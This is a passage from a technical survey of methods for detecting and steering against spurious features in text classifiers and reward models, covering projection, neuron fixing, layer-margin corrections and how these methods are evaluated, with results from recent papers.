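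Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured this kind of contamination in text generation. They steered language models towards ten concepts, using each concept's mean activation minus the average over all concepts. When they drew about 90% of the examples from one topic, the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic's direction. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the known topic direction raised it to 0.583. Their method, which keeps only directions along which the target concept varies more than the others do, reached 0.543 without topic labels. But it needs labelled examples of several other concepts, and they did not test it on classifiers.

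A projection can also remove one direction while leaving an overlapping one intact. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, derive a projection that makes a concept undetectable to linear classifiers but preserves the activations' covariance with the task label. It requires labels for both the concept and the task. Samanta and colleagues prove that a projection that spares an overlapping direction must stretch some activations by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. This minimum is 1.25 for a cosine of 0.6 and about 7 for 0.99. Sparing the genuine signal also doesn't correct a wrong detection. In the example, a projection that removes v and leaves g unchanged turns s into −0.75g, so the shortcut now counts as evidence against the label it used to support.

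### The effect of misses and false alarms

If a detector misses a shortcut, the steered classifier continues to use it, and correcting for a different shortcut can cause new errors. Suppose genuine evidence adds 1 to the score for the correct label, one shortcut adds 1.5 and another subtracts 1.5. The total is 1, so the classifier is right. If the detector finds only the first shortcut, steering removes its contribution and the total falls to −0.5, so the classifier is wrong.

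Missing a spurious feature does further harm in a reward model, because developers train other models to score highly on it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. They suggest this happens because spurious features correlate with one another, so suppressing one redirects training towards the rest.

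Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. To tell these apart, developers have to examine the answers a model produces after it is optimised against the corrected reward, and track several biases at once. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with this evidence.

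The harm from a false alarm depends on its cause:

- **The correlation is due to chance.** The direction may then have little to do with the task. A random direction among BERT's 768 dimensions removes on average 1/768, or 0.13%, of the squared length of any given signal.
- **The model does not use the feature.** Removing its exact direction leaves the scores of a linear classifier unchanged. Removing a contaminated direction does pure damage, as in the last row of the table above.
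- **The feature is genuine.** Steering then works as designed and makes the classifier worse. A toxicity classifier steered away from "idiot" would overlook insults.

Flagging a necessary feature such as negation is partly a correct detection and partly a false alarm of the last kind. The classifier should stop predicting "contradiction" from "never" alone, but none of the four operations can separate that use of the word from the legitimate one when applied to every text.

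### Correcting predictions without identifying a feature

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) use the model's own processing to decide which predictions to correct, without a detection step. In their main experiments, they used Llama 3.1 8B to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient had a given disease, covering 16 diseases. The prompt included a sentence stating the patient's gender, which they consider irrelevant to these diagnoses. Changing that sentence changed the answer for 9.7% of the records for gout and 53.5% for hypertension. The record stayed the same, so the sentence may have contradicted the record's pronouns in one of the two versions.

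The method applies the model's output layer to the activations of every layer, which shows how strongly each layer favours "Yes" over "No". This preference is the margin, m. The method compares the margin m<sub>e</sub> at an early layer, usually around layer 14 of 32, with the margin m<sub>l</sub> at the last layer, and computes a correction e:

1. If the two layers favour different answers, e = 0.
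2. If they agree and the preference has grown by more than a threshold τ, e = m<sub>e</sub>, which reinforces the preferred answer.
3. If they agree on "Yes" but the preference has not grown by that much, e = −m<sub>e</sub>, which opposes it.
4. If they agree on "No" without enough growth, e = 0.

During generation, the method adds αe to the score for "Yes" and subtracts it from the score for "No", so the margin changes by 2αe. With the reported settings of α = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, margins of 1.2 and 3.0 lead to an increase of 1.2, while margins of 1.2 and 1.5 lead to a decrease of 1.2. The rule reinforced 47% of the predictions, opposed 13% and left 40% alone.

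Reinforcement pushes towards an answer that the last layer already favours, so it is odd that it fixes any errors. Sakib and colleagues report that for most errors in this group, the model generated a different answer from the one its layers favoured. One possible reason is that the prompt also allowed "Questionable" as an answer, so part of the gain may come from turning undecided answers into definite ones.

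Overall, the method fixed 17.7% of errors and broke 1.3% of correct predictions. Because correct predictions were much more common than errors, this amounts to roughly 400 fixes and 200 new errors, and raises accuracy by a little over one percentage point. Adding the same shift to every record did more harm than good at every strength tested, so the gain depends on choosing which records to correct.

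They compared it with two methods that need counterfactual pairs. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the average difference in activation between paired prompts. FairSteer adds a vector only when a trained probe detects bias. Both used 30% of the records for training, and the table gives results on the rest.

| Method | Errors fixed | Correct predictions broken | Net gain in correct predictions |
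|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trajectory-Guided Steering | 17.7% | 1.2% | +146 |
| FairSteer | 11.0% | 1.5% | +19 |
| CAA | 2.0% | 0.3% | +3 |

The tuning seems fair. Sakib and colleagues first chose their settings on the test records, as they did for the two rival methods, but they got the same settings when they used the 30% split. Every setting they tried on these records gave a net gain. On notes about drug use, however, every setting with α of 0.5 or less gave a net loss, so using the method on a new dataset requires some examples with task labels.

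The corrections also made the model less dependent on gender. The share of records whose answer changed with the stated gender fell from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. The method fixed 19.8% of the errors that the model made for only one gender and 4.9% of those it made for both. Pushing all errors equally towards the correct answer fixed both kinds at nearly the same rate, so the errors made for only one gender were not easier to fix in general.

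Much of the model's dependence on gender remained. More than a third of the hypertension records still got a different answer when the gender changed, and the average rate across all diseases fell only from 25.1% to 21.5%. The rate rose by more than three percentage points for hypertriglyceridemia and venous insufficiency, where the method also broke more predictions than it fixed. The researchers could measure this only because they knew which feature to vary. Someone using the method against an unknown shortcut could count fixes and breaks, but could not check whether the model still relied on it.

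### Biases of reward models that yield to projection

For reward models, researchers have mostly steered against biases they listed in advance. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, project out directions in a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. For length, they take correct answers to maths problems and have a language model write longer versions. The difference between the mean activations of the long and short answers gives the direction p, and the correction is

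h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

usually with α = 1. They applied it to the last layer of five reward models. The table shows two of them, before and after projection. The last two rows come from a separate experiment in which the user suggests an answer.

| How often the reward model prefers | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Qwen-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| A short correct answer to a wrong one | 81.2% → 81.9% | 84.9% → 84.5% |
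| A long correct answer to a wrong one | 56.2% → 75.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| The user's answer, when it is wrong | 55.4% → 52.4% | 36.5% → 16.0% |
| The user's answer, when it is right | 78.0% → 19.6% | 57.0% → 16.8% |

These two models penalised long answers, perhaps because their developers had trained them not to reward length, while an older model favoured them. Projection reduced both biases because it removes the feature whatever its sign, whereas a length penalty would have made the newer models worse. Projection also nearly eliminated a penalty, averaging 22.6 percentage points, for expressions of uncertainty such as "I'm not entirely sure".

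Projection worked less well on agreement with the user. It made the models less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but it usually removed helpful agreement too. Fein and colleagues call such biases high-complexity, and those that projection can correct low-complexity. As a second check on this division, they trained linear classifiers on the activations, removed the direction each one used, and trained again. For length in AllenAI-Llama-8B, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly fell from 99.6% to 50.9%, so a single direction held nearly all the linear information. For harmful versus helpful agreement, the classifiers did poorly even before any direction was removed, with chances between 49% and 77% across the five models. A detector that reports "agrees with the user" has therefore found a feature that is spurious in some conversations and genuine in others, and a single projection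 cannot treat the two cases differently.

The division describes the observed effects of intervening and may not hold for every new model. Projection significantly reduced the preference for answers in certain positions in only three of the five models. The best projection strength also varied between models. In an experiment on stated confidence, full projection raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 in AllenAI-Llama-8B. Half-strength projection raised the correlation in both models.

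### Fixing neurons at their medians

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) look for individual neurons that track five properties of an answer: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They select the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly, positively or negatively, with each property on 500 examples. When the reward model scores an answer, they replace each selected neuron's activation with its median, so that it no longer varies between answers. Using the median worked better than using zero. The intervention changed 1.7% of the neurons in the reward model GRM and 0.085% in FsfairX.

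The direct gains were very small. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX. When the better answer was the shorter one, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 78.0%. A simple length penalty raised it to 85.1% and gave higher overall accuracy, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the better answer was longer. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids most such trade-offs, but it left most of the length bias in FsfairX in place.

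Correcting for length may also have replaced the length bias with a bias toward exclamation marks. After training on preferences from GRM, the language model Gemma 2 used an average of 0.50 exclamation marks per answer with the unmodified reward model, 0.66 with the length penalty and 0.62 with another length correction. The average was 0.49 with the neuron method, which targeted exclamation marks as well as length.

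### Removing directions during training

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes directions while the model is learning, in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025). As Fein and colleagues summarise it, the method uses directions obtained from sparse autoencoders to steer fine-tuning away from misaligned behaviour. Fine-tuning cannot lower the loss through a removed direction, so the model has to rely on other information.

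Training the classifier further after removing a direction should make some detection errors less harmful than they are when the direction is removed only at run time. If the removed direction contains part of a genuine signal, the remaining weights can adapt and may recover that signal from elsewhere in the activations. SHIFT, the method in which people choose autoencoder directions to ablate, also benefited greatly from further training. But further training doesn't make a missed spurious feature less harmful, because the classifier can still reduce its training loss by using it.

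Retraining also makes it less important which projection is used. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the erasure method that Ravuru and Srivastava used, gives an example with two variables: X<sub>1</sub>, which is unrelated to a concept Z, and X<sub>2</sub> = X<sub>1</sub> + Z. Setting X<sub>2</sub> to zero removes Z and changes the data by a mean squared distance of 2. Replacing X<sub>2</sub> with X<sub>1</sub> also removes Z, but changes the data by only 1. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either kind of projection. The projection that changes the data less is better mainly when the classifier stays fixed, as in run-time steering.

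### Checks on a combined system

A system that detects shortcuts and then steers against them needs four kinds of evidence:

1. **Use.** Changing the feature in the text, or its representation in the network, changes the prediction. A correlation between a neuron and a property of the text is not enough.
2. **Illegitimacy.** Someone with knowledge of the task, or a judge model that people have checked, decides that the feature is no reason for the label. For agreement with the user, this decision has to depend on the context.
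3. **A held-out test of the correction.** The steered classifier depends less on the feature in texts that played no part in finding the direction or choosing the strength.
4. **Damage.** The correction does not break too many correct predictions, overall or in any group.

The accuracy lost to a correction is easy to underestimate. Fein and colleagues found that average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when they combined their corrections for length, position and uncertainty. They tested whether the loss was smaller than 5 points, but that is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so a correction could pass the test and still drop a model several places.

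In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) propose the side-effect ratio, the number of answers that steering makes wrong divided by the number it changes. Their method finds autoencoder directions that correlate with correct answers and adds them to the activations. One version adds one direction per layer, and another keeps only directions that improve results on validation data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the first version had a ratio of 0.21, compared with 0.41 for fine-tuning, which had almost the same accuracy. The rates that Sakib and colleagues report imply a ratio of about 0.32 for their method and 0.47 for FairSteer, counting only answers that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

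A method that fixes one answer and changes nothing else gets a perfect ratio of zero, so the number of fixes matters too. The ratio also covers only the task on which it is computed. For example, the version of CorrSteer that did well on MMLU lowered average accuracy on maths problems from 54.4% to 40.3%, with very large differences between runs.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tries to predict side effects before any steering. For 300 autoencoder directions in each of four language models, Duan measured whether adding the direction changed the output consistently across texts, and how many other features it disturbed relative to its effect. A simple regression predicted both measures from properties such as how close the direction lies to others. Among new directions in GPT-2, those predicted to do well were more consistent and less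 disruptive. In Pythia-70M only consistency clearly improved, and in Llama 3.1 8B only disruption did. The most useful predictors also differed between models, so the regression must be refitted for each model. The regression can help choose between candidate directions, but it gives no evidence about whether a direction represents a shortcut.

### Tested and untested combinations

The next table lists the combinations that researchers have tested.

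| Source of the target | Correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People judge autoencoder directions (SHIFT) | Ablate the directions they reject | Largely removed a gender shortcut that the researchers knew about |
| Attribution through attention heads | Switch off the heads | Removed most of the harm from planted actor names |
| Features proposed and tested by *UNMASK* | Erase their directions | Helped BERT on CivilComments and harmed it on MNLI |
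| Variation among the classifier's errors (MARLA) | Adjust output scores along those directions | Raised worst-group accuracy without naming a feature |
| Margins across layers | Shift output scores | Fixed more predictions than it broke, without naming a feature |
| A list of known reward-model biases | Project out directions or fix neurons | Projection worked for length and uncertainty but not for agreement; fixing neurons had small effects |

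Other combinations are still only proposals. One could build counterfactual pairs from the words that a corpus test or an attribution method flags, then project out the resulting direction. The automatic searches for reward-model biases could also supply targets for projection, but He and colleagues used their findings to retrain the reward model instead. A bias like the preference for triple spaces would be a good test of projection, because it raises the reward on some topics and lowers it on others, which a fixed change to the score cannot correct.
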